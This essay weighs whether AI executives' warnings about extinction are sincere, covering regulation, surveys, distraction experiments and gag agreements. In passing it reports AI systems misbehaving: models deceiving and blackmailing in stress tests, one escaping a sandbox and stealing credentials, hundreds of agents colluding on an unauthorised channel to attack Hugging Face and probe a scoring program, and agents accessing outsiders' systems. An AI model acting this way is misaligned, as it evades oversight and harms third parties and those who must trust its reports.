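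Stigler's figures show that politicians can favour small firms within a scheme that serves the industry. In 1959 the smallest US refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, while the largest received 3.8%. He thought small firms had more influence in politics than in the market, and so got more than their share. The quotas still raised prices for all oil buyers. An exemption for small AI companies is therefore weak evidence that a rule serves the public, and it matters more whether a new company can grow large under the rule.

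### Whether talk of extinction hides present harms

Sacks and Ng worry about too much regulation, but many of those who call extinction talk a distraction want more regulation of what AI companies already do. Their complaint predates the executives' statement of May 2023. *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study published in August 2022, records the concern that stories about superintelligence, while important, may distract from "the pressing issues of the day".

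When the statement appeared, Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which promotes ethical AI development, called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". In Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, Baker lists harms the statement left out, including biased algorithms, exploited workers, stolen data and climate damage. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the signatories to people shouting "hold me back!", though he thought most of them meant well. Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation published the statement, replied that it would be reckless either to ignore present harms or to attend only to them.

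Critics worry that warnings about extinction divert money and staff as well as media attention. Bristow and colleagues record the complaint that talk of extinction has "hijacked" the conversation among regulators, academics and funders, and that it helps companies recruit while they continue to cause harm. Researchers who study extinction risk dispute that their field gets the larger share of resources. Some critics also suspect that wealthy people worry about extinction because it is one of the few AI disasters that would affect them. If so, an executive might focus on extinction without intending to mislead anyone.

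Swoboda and colleagues set out the distraction argument in two premises. The first is that talk of extinction has four effects: it increases hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, it helps companies keep public debate on future risks, and it leads politicians to write laws about future systems. The second premise is that these effects distract from the harm AI does now. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone if talk of extinction did cause it.

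Critics of this view doubt that warnings of extinction explain the executives' prominence. Leaders of tobacco and energy companies also dominated debates about their products, usually by playing the risks down, so wealth and power seem enough to explain it. AI companies also don't always steer the debate towards the future. In February 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" and withdrew the feature for further testing. This example is limited evidence, however, because the pictures had already embarrassed Google in public and Pichai could hardly change the subject.

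Their evidence on politicians is better. Newsom signed several bills about deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of people) around the time he vetoed the bill about catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. Yet these examples show only that politicians did something about present harms. They don't rule out the possibility that politicians would have done more if they had spent less time on extinction.

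On the second premise, Swoboda and colleagues deny that attention to one danger always comes at the expense of another, but they concede there may be some trade-offs. For example, a regulator worried about prejudice may want developers to remove biased material from their training data, which would do little to stop a system that had escaped human control.

The claim that executives use fear to preserve self-regulation also conflicts with the claim that they use it to obtain favourable rules (regulatory capture), unless they want different treatment for different issues. A company might welcome rules for powerful models that nobody has built yet but resist rules on copyright, discrimination or working conditions, which would cost it money immediately. This combined claim is more plausible than either claim alone, and researchers can test it against the companies' lobbying records.

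### What the experiments found

The best direct evidence on distraction comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 and registered their hypotheses in advance. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

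Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about AI's threat to human existence, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. The participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. The later experiments also asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

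Reading headlines about extinction raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. But participants in every group still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than extinction, and more likely to do so. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points, whereas a distraction would have lowered them. The rise in the third experiment was smaller and could have been due to chance.

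One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested, the difference had a p-value of 0.051, just missing the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The third experiment, which had more participants, found no such difference. Together, the results make a large effect on the public unlikely but leave a small one possible.

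*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes from the study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes herself was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich statement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. The experiments measured responses to a few headlines, not to years of news coverage. They also varied the danger described but not the speaker, so they cannot show whether a warning from Altman distracts people more than one from an academic.

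The surveys also do not show what happens in a legislature or a newsroom. A survey participant can give extinction and biased hiring software eight points each, but a committee chair with time for one hearing this month has to choose between them, as does an editor with one front page. Legislators also hear from lobbyists, who can raise the same subject every week. Swoboda and colleagues report that, outside the laboratory, Google searches for AI ethics and funding for organisations that work on it held steady or grew as talk of extinction spread. But those figures date from 2023, and they do not show how much the searches and funding would have grown without that talk.

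Warnings about extinction may also leave people passive. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that the public becomes more concerned about AI when it hears about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health. They think people avoid thoughts of their own death and find it hard to picture themselves in a story about the end of humanity. The researchers work for campaign and policy groups and want messages that stir people to act, so the finding is useful to them. If they are right, a story about extinction could protect AI companies by replacing one that would have made readers angrier. An executive who wanted a quiet public would then avoid talking about jobs, yet Amodei has made job losses one of his best-known warnings.

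## The view that the executives mean it and know more than outsiders

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks all the cynical explanations of the warnings are "clearly false". He gives three reasons: AI experts outside the big companies are just as worried, the executives said the same things before they had companies, and such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". Alexander has taken a public position on AI risk himself, having helped write *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that can end with AI killing everyone, but anyone can check his first two claims against documents and surveys. Other defenders add that executives see evidence the public does not.

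### Fears that came before the companies

Elon Musk was warning publicly about AI by 2014, before he co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and xAI in 2023. In August 2014 he wrote on Twitter that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and in October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that it was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. He had already invested in two AI start-ups, DeepMind and Vicarious, and said he had done so to keep an eye on the field. Shane Legg discussed the dangers of superintelligent machines in his doctoral thesis in 2008, two years before he founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman.

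Sam Altman, then running Y Combinator, wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Emails released in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show that in May he told Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". In a June email he proposed a laboratory in which safety would be "a first-class requirement".

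Private letters are usually better evidence of sincerity than speeches, because the writer has no public to impress. Altman, however, was writing to Musk, a very rich man who was known to fear AI and whose support he wanted. Musk's lawsuit accuses him of exploiting that fear. An email from September 2017 is harder to explain as flattery. Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two other founders of OpenAI, told Musk that the control he was asking for could make him a dictator if the company built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Musk was their main donor, so they risked losing a lot of money by saying this. In the same email they raised a doubt about Altman that the public now shares, asking him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?"

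Alexander's best example is Dario Amodei, who was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford when he joined a long discussion about AI risk on 27 October 2013. Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell had called the meeting to question the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superhuman AI. Karnofsky says at the start of the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, that he, Amodei and the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt often complained to each other about what MIRI was doing. Amodei had clearly been thinking about AI risk for some time before he had anything to sell.

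But Amodei often argued the sceptical side. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI described an AI that pursues smiling faces instead of human happiness and so fills the universe with smiles. According to the summary MIRI (2014) published, Amodei and Steinhardt found this class of failures "implausible". They also thought it should not be too hard to examine the internal state of an AI that only answers questions. Amodei doubted that using methods that nobody fully understood would necessarily make an AI dangerous.

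Alexander's claim that the executives gave "the exact same warnings" before they had companies therefore overstates Amodei's position in 2013. He took the danger seriously then, but became more worried after he started working in AI the following year. His worry may have grown because he learned how the systems behave, or because he had joined a profession where more people shared it.

By 2017 Amodei's views were much closer to his present ones. He was working on safety at OpenAI, then still a nonprofit. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), a blogger's notes on a talk with him that July, describes him as concerned about AI risk. He thought the most valuable safety research would also help solve current problems. In an interview the same month, 80,000 Hours' *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017), he described a safety team of two people, with a third about to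 join. He also wondered how to get rival organisations to cooperate once more of them saw how powerful AI was, and hoped it could be done.

Amodei's 2026 essay, in which he asks the industry to slow down, addresses the same problem. He had also pressed the issue inside OpenAI. In 2017 he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested to the executives that AI laboratories form a coalition and eventually work with an international body modelled on NATO. Hedley told the *New Yorker*, in a passage Alexander quotes, that Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win. Amodei was paid to work on safety, so he had a professional interest in the subject, but he gained little from repeatedly raising it with colleagues who wanted to talk about something else.

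These documents refute the claim that the executives invented their fears to sell a product, but they do not rule out that money has influenced those fears since. A man who sincerely believes that organic food is healthier may buy an organic farm ten years later and then be slow to accept any study that finds no difference. Similarly, a founder whose early belief becomes profitable has a reason to repeat it often, emphasise the parts that customers like, and avoid re-examining it.

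### Whether people without a stake agree

The largest body of evidence on what other researchers think comes from a survey that Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has led four times since 2016. Her team conducted the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the team emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at one of six leading venues, such as the conference NeurIPS. About 10% replied. After removing people it had invited by mistake, the team had 1,580 respondents.

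The main question on the danger was how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. The mean was higher, at 18.3%, because some respondents gave very high numbers. Across this question and two variants of it, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

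The question covers more than extinction, so a researcher who expects people to survive but lose control of their future could also give a high number. Answers also vary too widely for a median of 10% to mean that researchers agree on that figure. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers in the 2023 round ran from 0% to 70%.

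Alexander says that most respondents are academics with no company affiliation. The survey team thinks the sample probably contains too few people from frontier AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it drew on. This supports Alexander's point, since employees of Anthropic and OpenAI can hardly have produced the result. But Portfolio gives no separate figures for academia and industry, so readers cannot tell from it whether academics are "just as concerned" as company staff. Some professors also have a stake in AI, because they consult for companies or hope to found one.

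The low response rate is a more serious weakness. A critical article about the 2023 round, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, raised the possibility that the survey was biased towards alarm. Researchers who worry about extinction may be keener to answer questions about it. In a forum discussion of that round, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked how large such a bias might be, and considered the case in which worried researchers were three times as likely to reply. If that had happened in 2024, the 51% who gave at least 10% would represent about 26% of all the researchers invited:

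(51 ÷ 3) ÷ (51 ÷ 3 + 49) = 17 ÷ 66 ≈ 26%.

Even then, about a quarter of the field would see a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe.

Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate the survey's methods because of misunderstandings. Her team compared response rates across groups in 2023 and found that most were similar. This comparison can test for bias related to traits the team already knows about, but it cannot show what people who didn't respond thought.

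Many of the same researchers worry more about other things. In the 2024 survey, 83% saw substantial or extreme cause for concern over the next thirty years in AI spreading false information, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Asked what pace of development would make them most optimistic, only 34% chose a slower one, and another 34% chose a faster one. Portfolio also cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. A researcher can put the risk at 10% and worry more about something else without contradiction, but these answers give little support to the idea that academics share Amodei's priorities.

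Later studies had similar results but are harder to compare. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, and 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The sample was small, and the researchers answered after a month of alarming headlines. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave each of 18 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. But the study counted a loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, a far lower threshold than extinction.

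Agreement is also weaker evidence when people get their opinions from each other. Kauk asked 241 large language models the AI Impacts question and got a median answer of 10%. Their answers varied far less than researchers' answers. He doubts that the models made independent judgements, partly because 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Human researchers read the same surveys and the same famous people, though their more varied answers suggest that they copy less.

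The most famous of those names are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Alexander writes that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton had worked for Google for ten years before he left in 2023. Google is not paying him to warn anyone now, which is the relevant point for a conflict of interest. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, and added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

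Bengio has spent his career mainly at the University of Montreal. He told Canada's House of Commons in March 2026 that models able to evade human control were "on the horizon". He chairs the International AI Safety Report and founded LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to build safer AI. His work now depends on people taking the danger seriously, though that is a much smaller interest than Amodei's billions.

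Christiano, who worked with Amodei on safety at OpenAI and left in 2021, has become more worried about the near future. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

Alexander is right that many people fear AI without profiting from it, but other experts without a stake in the leading companies disagree with them. Heidy Khlaaf, once a safety engineer at OpenAI and now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objects that nobody can prove or disprove the predictions. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, she compares them to religious arguments. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is not worried either, though he now runs an AI company that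 Alexander values at $3 billion.

### What insiders see first

Executives can also claim to know things that no survey respondent could. A frontier AI company tests a model internally before the public can use it, so its staff see the test results, failures and records of what the model did, and can compare it with the next model already in training. Anthropic's researchers, for example, have seen models deceive people in stress tests and resort to blackmail in simulated settings. In one recent experiment, a model broke out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it, and stole credentials to finish its task, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*.

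The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, shows how much insiders can learn from a single incident. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, could hack into computer systems. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, investigated and published its findings in August 2026 in "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration". About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents mostly seemed to be trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

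An outsider who read only that someone had hacked Hugging Face would have learned little about AI. From the messages, METR could see that hundreds of agents had coordinated without being told to, and could examine their reasoning. This evidence bears directly on whether people can keep control of such systems, and OpenAI had it weeks before METR published its report on 26 August.

Yet OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible for the attack, which took place from 11 to 13 July and which Hugging Face disclosed on the 16th. Access to the records is useful only if the company looks at them in time. METR's investigation shows that a company can also share its access, so an executive who says he has seen worrying results may be able to let an independent group examine them instead of asking the public to trust him.

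Outsiders still have to take some important claims on trust. In "An Alien Mind", an essay published on 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that internal results had made him more confident that progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. If he is right, he has seen early evidence of something very important. But OpenAI also benefits when investors believe him, and readers could not examine the results.

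Past forecasts offer a rough check on whether insiders know more. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, expected much slower progress than occurred. AI experts also underestimated the pace, though by less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd suggests that a good rule would have been to expect whatever the leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months.

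This supports the argument from access, but less than it seems. A company leader who always predicts rapid progress will look well informed whenever progress is rapid, even if he has learned nothing from his unreleased models. Leaders also control part of what they predict, because they decide what to build and when to release it. Still, a listener who ignored their statements about what AI would soon be able to do would have been misled more often than one who believed them but allowed for some delay.

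### From capabilities to extinction

Knowing what a model can do is different from knowing whether its successors will kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, also said the risk from today's models is low. His estimate is therefore mostly about models that do not exist yet, which even insiders cannot examine.

People who have seen the evidence inside the companies give different numbers, although they should give similar ones if that evidence pointed to a particular probability. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk of extinction at about 50%, without saying by when. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Both estimates appear in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). The different deadlines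 and conditions explain some of the gap with Hubinger, but insiders still seem to disagree about as much as researchers in general do. Khlaaf, who has also worked inside OpenAI, rejects estimating such probabilities at all.

Much of the relevant knowledge is also outside AI companies. If an AI tried to kill everyone with an engineered virus, somebody would have to make the virus and spread it. A company can test how well its unreleased model designs a virus on paper, but its executives have no special knowledge of how hard the laboratory work is. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the effects of AI, told Scripps News that a cleverer AI could trick a person into making and releasing the virus. Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon professor with doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, thinks the laboratory work would probably fail, because the sequence, temperature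 and order of the steps all have to be right.

Alex Kantrowitz of Big Technology calls the percentages "guesswork", though he thinks discounting the fears completely would be unwise. Both judgements are reasonable. A danger that nobody can measure may still be large, and the Hugging Face attack gave people a reason to take loss of control more seriously. But executives deserve much more trust when they describe what their models did last month than when they estimate the chance that AI will end the world.

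### "Better us than others"

The agreement among AI executives is less impressive than it seems, because people's views on AI affect whether they become AI executives. Suppose only 50 of 1,000 computer scientists believe that AI will soon transform the world, and every founder of a frontier AI company is one of them. The founders would all agree about this even though the other 950 disagreed. Someone who expects little from AI has no reason to start such a company, and someone who fears it too much to build it won't start one either. That leaves people who think both that AI is powerful enough to be dangerous and that they should build it.

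The second of these beliefs needs an argument of its own, which usually goes like this:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI soon, whatever we do.
2. How safe it is depends on who builds it first.
3. We are more careful than the people who would otherwise be ahead.
4. By joining the race we do not speed it up enough to cancel the benefit.

Altman stated the first step of this argument in his 2015 email to Musk and assumed much of the rest. David Krueger, who runs the AI-risk nonprofit Evitable, disputes the argument. In testimony to Canadian parliamentarians published by openparliament.ca, he said that the fears go back decades and that calling them a corporate stunt is "demonstrably false". But he also thought company leaders were wrong to believe that nobody can stop the race, because governments could restrict the computer chips and energy it depends on. He listed the belief that somebody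 else would do it anyway and the desire for "tons of money" among the leaders' reasons for continuing.

The fourth step may matter most. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 20% if a careless company builds powerful AI first and 10% if a careful one does. A careful newcomer with a 30% chance of coming first would lower the overall risk from 20% to 17%. But if its arrival also made every company hurry, adding four percentage points to the risk whoever came first, the overall risk would be 21%, higher than if the newcomer had stayed out. Nobody has measured the real figures, and a founder has every reason to hope that the risk added by hurrying is small.

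AI companies that warn about a dangerous race may have helped speed it up. In a 2023 forum discussion under Akash's *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, one commenter noted that the leaders of the race were all "AI Safety companies" and that ChatGPT had drawn billions of dollars into making AI more capable. Other companies might have done the same a little later, so the comment doesn't show how much OpenAI sped up the race.

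The case for founding an AI company is the kind of argument that motivated reasoning is most likely to affect. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in a 1990 review that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only if they can find reasons that would seem good to a neutral observer. When the evidence is clear, they usually accept it. The case for founding an AI company leaves far more room for wishful thinking because each step depends on guesses about rivals and the future.

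Whether people form a belief before or after they acquire an interest in it also matters. In a 1995 experiment by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues, pairs of participants read the same file on a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident and tried to agree on a settlement from opposite sides. 28% of pairs failed to agree when they learned their sides before reading the file, compared with 6% when they learned them afterwards.

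Amodei believed AI could be dangerous before he had a company, so his stake in Anthropic cannot explain how he came to that belief. But self-interest could have influenced his belief that Anthropic should be among those building the most powerful AI. He left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with colleagues in 2021, so he was judging whether the world needed a more careful company while deciding whether to lead one. He may have judged correctly, but his early fears are not evidence that he did.

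People who shared those fears could have tested the reasoning, but many chose not to. *What just happened?*, an essay on the AI safety movement, argues that many people in the movement accepted such arguments about how to make AGI go well but were committed to "almost never calling out misuse" of them. Founders therefore heard less criticism from the people best placed to give it.

The history of these companies also complicates the argument. Altman and Musk started OpenAI partly because they did not trust Google, which owned DeepMind. Amodei and his colleagues then left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and Musk founded xAI after falling out with OpenAI. The founders' fear of a race was probably sincere each time, but each new company added a competitor, and they cannot all have been right that their own company was the most careful.

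## The view that the conflict leads insiders to say too little

Many people who profit from AI have more reason to reassure than to alarm, because customers, investors and governments can all harm a company that frightens them. If insiders usually act on that incentive, the public hears less about the danger than they know. Critics who distrust the warnings assume instead that money pushes AI executives towards alarm.

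### What the optimists sell

Jensen Huang was the most prominent critic of the warnings of September 2026. He was then chief executive of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that AI companies use. The Business Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says there’s ‘0% chance’ that world will end in 2030* (2026) reported that he opposed new regulation and wanted the industry to "go as fast as we can", though without shipping unsafe products. Of the people giving the warnings, he said they "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", in a remark that Hong (2026) used as a headline. He suggested that some wanted attention or had political goals, and that companies asking for special AI rules might be trying to escape their duties under existing law, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What did Jensen Huang say about AI ending the world by 2030?*

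Huang had a larger financial interest than any of the people he accused at Anthropic. He owned about 3.61% of Nvidia when he resigned on 12 November for reasons unrelated to AI risk. Onmanorama's *Nvidia CEO and co-founder Jensen Huang steps down* (2026) valued the company at $4 trillion, which made his shares worth about $144 billion, roughly seven times the value of Amodei's Anthropic shares at their offer price. A slowdown would probably also hurt Nvidia sooner, because Nvidia needs its customers to keep building data centres, while Anthropic could keep selling its existing models.

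Huang answered that Nvidia does well only if people use AI safely. That is a good argument about accidents that would scare off next year's customers, but it is much weaker for a catastrophe that might happen in ten years, because shareholders can collect their profits long before then.

His figure of 0% also applies to a narrower claim than it seems to. He was talking about the world ending in 2030, whereas Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave his estimate of more than 10% for the next ten years, so both men could be right. If such percentages are guesswork, as Alex Kantrowitz says, the 0% figure is guesswork too.

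Mark Zuckerberg dismissed fears about AI long before Meta's current chatbot. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he chose "more hysterical". According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg invited Elon Musk to dinner in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm by moving into AI. If Metz's account is right, Zuckerberg worried that talk of danger would bring regulation, rather than using such talk to obtain favourable rules.

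Yann LeCun was one of the Facebook researchers at that dinner. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence, which develops "world models", systems meant to learn how the physical world behaves. He argues that large language models will never reach human-level intelligence, which makes them sound less dangerous and is also the reason to invest in his alternative. But LeCun was playing down fears of an AI takeover years before he founded the company, so Scott Alexander's defence of Amodei applies to him too. The company does give him a reason to keep the opinion he already held.

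In late 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely made a broader comparison, between the heads of specialised AI companies and those of much larger technology companies. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all said that AI could cause human extinction, while most heads of the larger companies had dismissed the idea or avoided it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about artificial general intelligence arriving, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon had called the fear of an AI overlord "overhyped". Musk was the only serving head of a large technology company who said plainly that AI threatened human existence. Lovely reasoned that if talk of extinction helped the industry, its richest companies would be spreading it.

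His comparison is good evidence against a conspiracy across the technology industry, but weaker evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic, whose interests differ from Microsoft's. A young company may gain from frightening talk if it needs to convince investors that its only product will transform the world. A company that already sells software to most large businesses has more to lose from such talk.

Lovely also noticed that leaders who had warned about AI were becoming more optimistic as their companies grew. In September 2024 Altman published an essay on the coming "Intelligence Age" that did not mention extinction, and a month later Amodei published a long essay on how well things could go. Lovely attributed the change mainly to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators, though he allowed that the two men might have changed their minds. The trend did not last. Commercial pressure may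 encourage silence, but it did not stop Amodei from asking the industry to slow down in September 2026, or Altman from agreeing, when both companies were worth far more.

### What large companies put in writing

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, looked for the same reticence in company documents. They studied the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value in December 2025, and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900. They collected each company's annual report and anything else it had published about AI risks, 539 documents in all. They used a language model to check relevant passages against a list of 24 risks, and people then reviewed every classification. A company counted as recognising a risk if it acknowledged that the risk existed or mattered, even if it described no response.

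Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risks, as did an estimated 62% of the largest 1,000. Companies wrote most often about discrimination (41% of the top 100) and about weapons and cyberattacks (35%). Only 4% mentioned AI systems with dangerous capabilities, and none mentioned companies or states racing to deploy AI at the expense of safety. But the 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* had rated both among the most severe risks. Just 3% of companies acknowledged that AI could increase inequality or unemployment, a danger that chief executives discuss freely in interviews.

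The top 100 included 13 developers of general-purpose AI, such as Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba. On average, they acknowledged 8.1 of the 24 risks, more than other companies did. Eleven of the 13 acknowledged discrimination, but only two acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that acts against the goals of the people who design or use it. Misalignment is central to most accounts of how AI could escape human control.

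These results fit the view that companies say too little, but a company that leaves a risk out of a document is not necessarily hiding it. A food company may not mention misaligned AI because it has never thought about it. Annual reports also concentrate on what could hurt the company, and Saeri and colleagues note that firms tend to neglect risks whose harm falls on the public. This second explanation is more convincing for the 13 developers, who can hardly have overlooked a subject that their own researchers study. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that matter most to the debate, are missing because they were not listed on a stock exchange.

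Companies also choose when and how to describe their own accidents. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who campaigns for AI regulation, complained that in a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders, Anthropic attributed them to the way it had set up its tests "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later retreated from the letter, according to Calvin's list of complaints in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. OpenAI delayed before telling Australia that one of its agents had opened files belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. A delay need not be a cover-up, since investigating an incident takes time, but outsiders may not know to ask about an incident until the company discloses it.

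### How equity and exit agreements keep employees quiet

Employees often know about problems that their company has not published, but they also have a financial stake in the company. AI companies pay researchers partly in equity that vests, or becomes theirs, only after they have worked there for a set time. A researcher who resigns in protest before then loses it. Even vested shares in a private company can be hard to sell, so someone who left years ago may still lose money if the company's value falls.

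In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, risked losing their vested equity, which was pay they had already earned rather than extra money offered for their silence.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign when he left in April 2024. He had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence. He expected the refusal to cost him about 85% of his family's net worth, roughly $1.7 million in equity according to the *New York Times*. After Piper's report, Altman said he was embarrassed by the clause and had not known about it. He added that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity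 and never would, even from people who had refused to sign. The company also released most former employees from their promises.

The clause could silence former employees even if OpenAI never enforced it, because they only had to believe that it might. Suppose 100 people leave a company and 40 of them think it is reckless. If 36 of the 40 sign an agreement with such a clause, the public hears from four critics and may conclude that hardly anyone inside is worried. Former employees who admire the company can still say so, because the agreement doesn't restrict praise.

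In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter asking AI companies to give up non-disparagement agreements. They pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly cover reports of illegal conduct, while much of what worried them was legal. The next month, an Anthropic co-founder acknowledged that his company had also put non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

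### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote on X that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were racing towards AI that could improve itself beyond human control. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of a race, though he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He also thought that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

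In one passage of the post, Coxon argued for this view. He denied that the talk of extinction was a marketing stunt and claimed nearly the reverse, that many executives and senior researchers choose careful words for the press to sound reasonable, then admit their fears in private. According to the Turkish translation in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he also thought that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed the danger, while people at Anthropic understood it but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would be responsible.

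Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and its employees must stay for six before any equity vests. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he therefore no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". But he still held OpenAI shares, whose value his warnings could reduce. He called them "blood money" at Stanford University on 9 November but said he was keeping them because he liked money. After people mocked him online, he promised to give their full value to AI safety organisations, as The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reported.

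His sacrifice is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but he offered little proof of misconduct. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but that he feared what competitive pressure would lead to later. His post also did not name the executives who were more frightened in private than in public.

Coxon also remained bound by a confidentiality agreement after he left Anthropic. On 13 November he said that a chart from the company's presentation to investors had been a major factor in his decision to leave. The chart showed gains in training efficiency over time, but its vertical axis had no numbers, and a footnote described the points as internal approximations for illustration only. Coxon thought the curve showed that progress was accelerating. Omar Khattab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology replied that the footnote left the chart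 with no content. Coxon wished he could give the absolute figures, which might have settled the argument, but said he would not break his agreement, according to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a bolsa lo empujó a renunciar* (2026).

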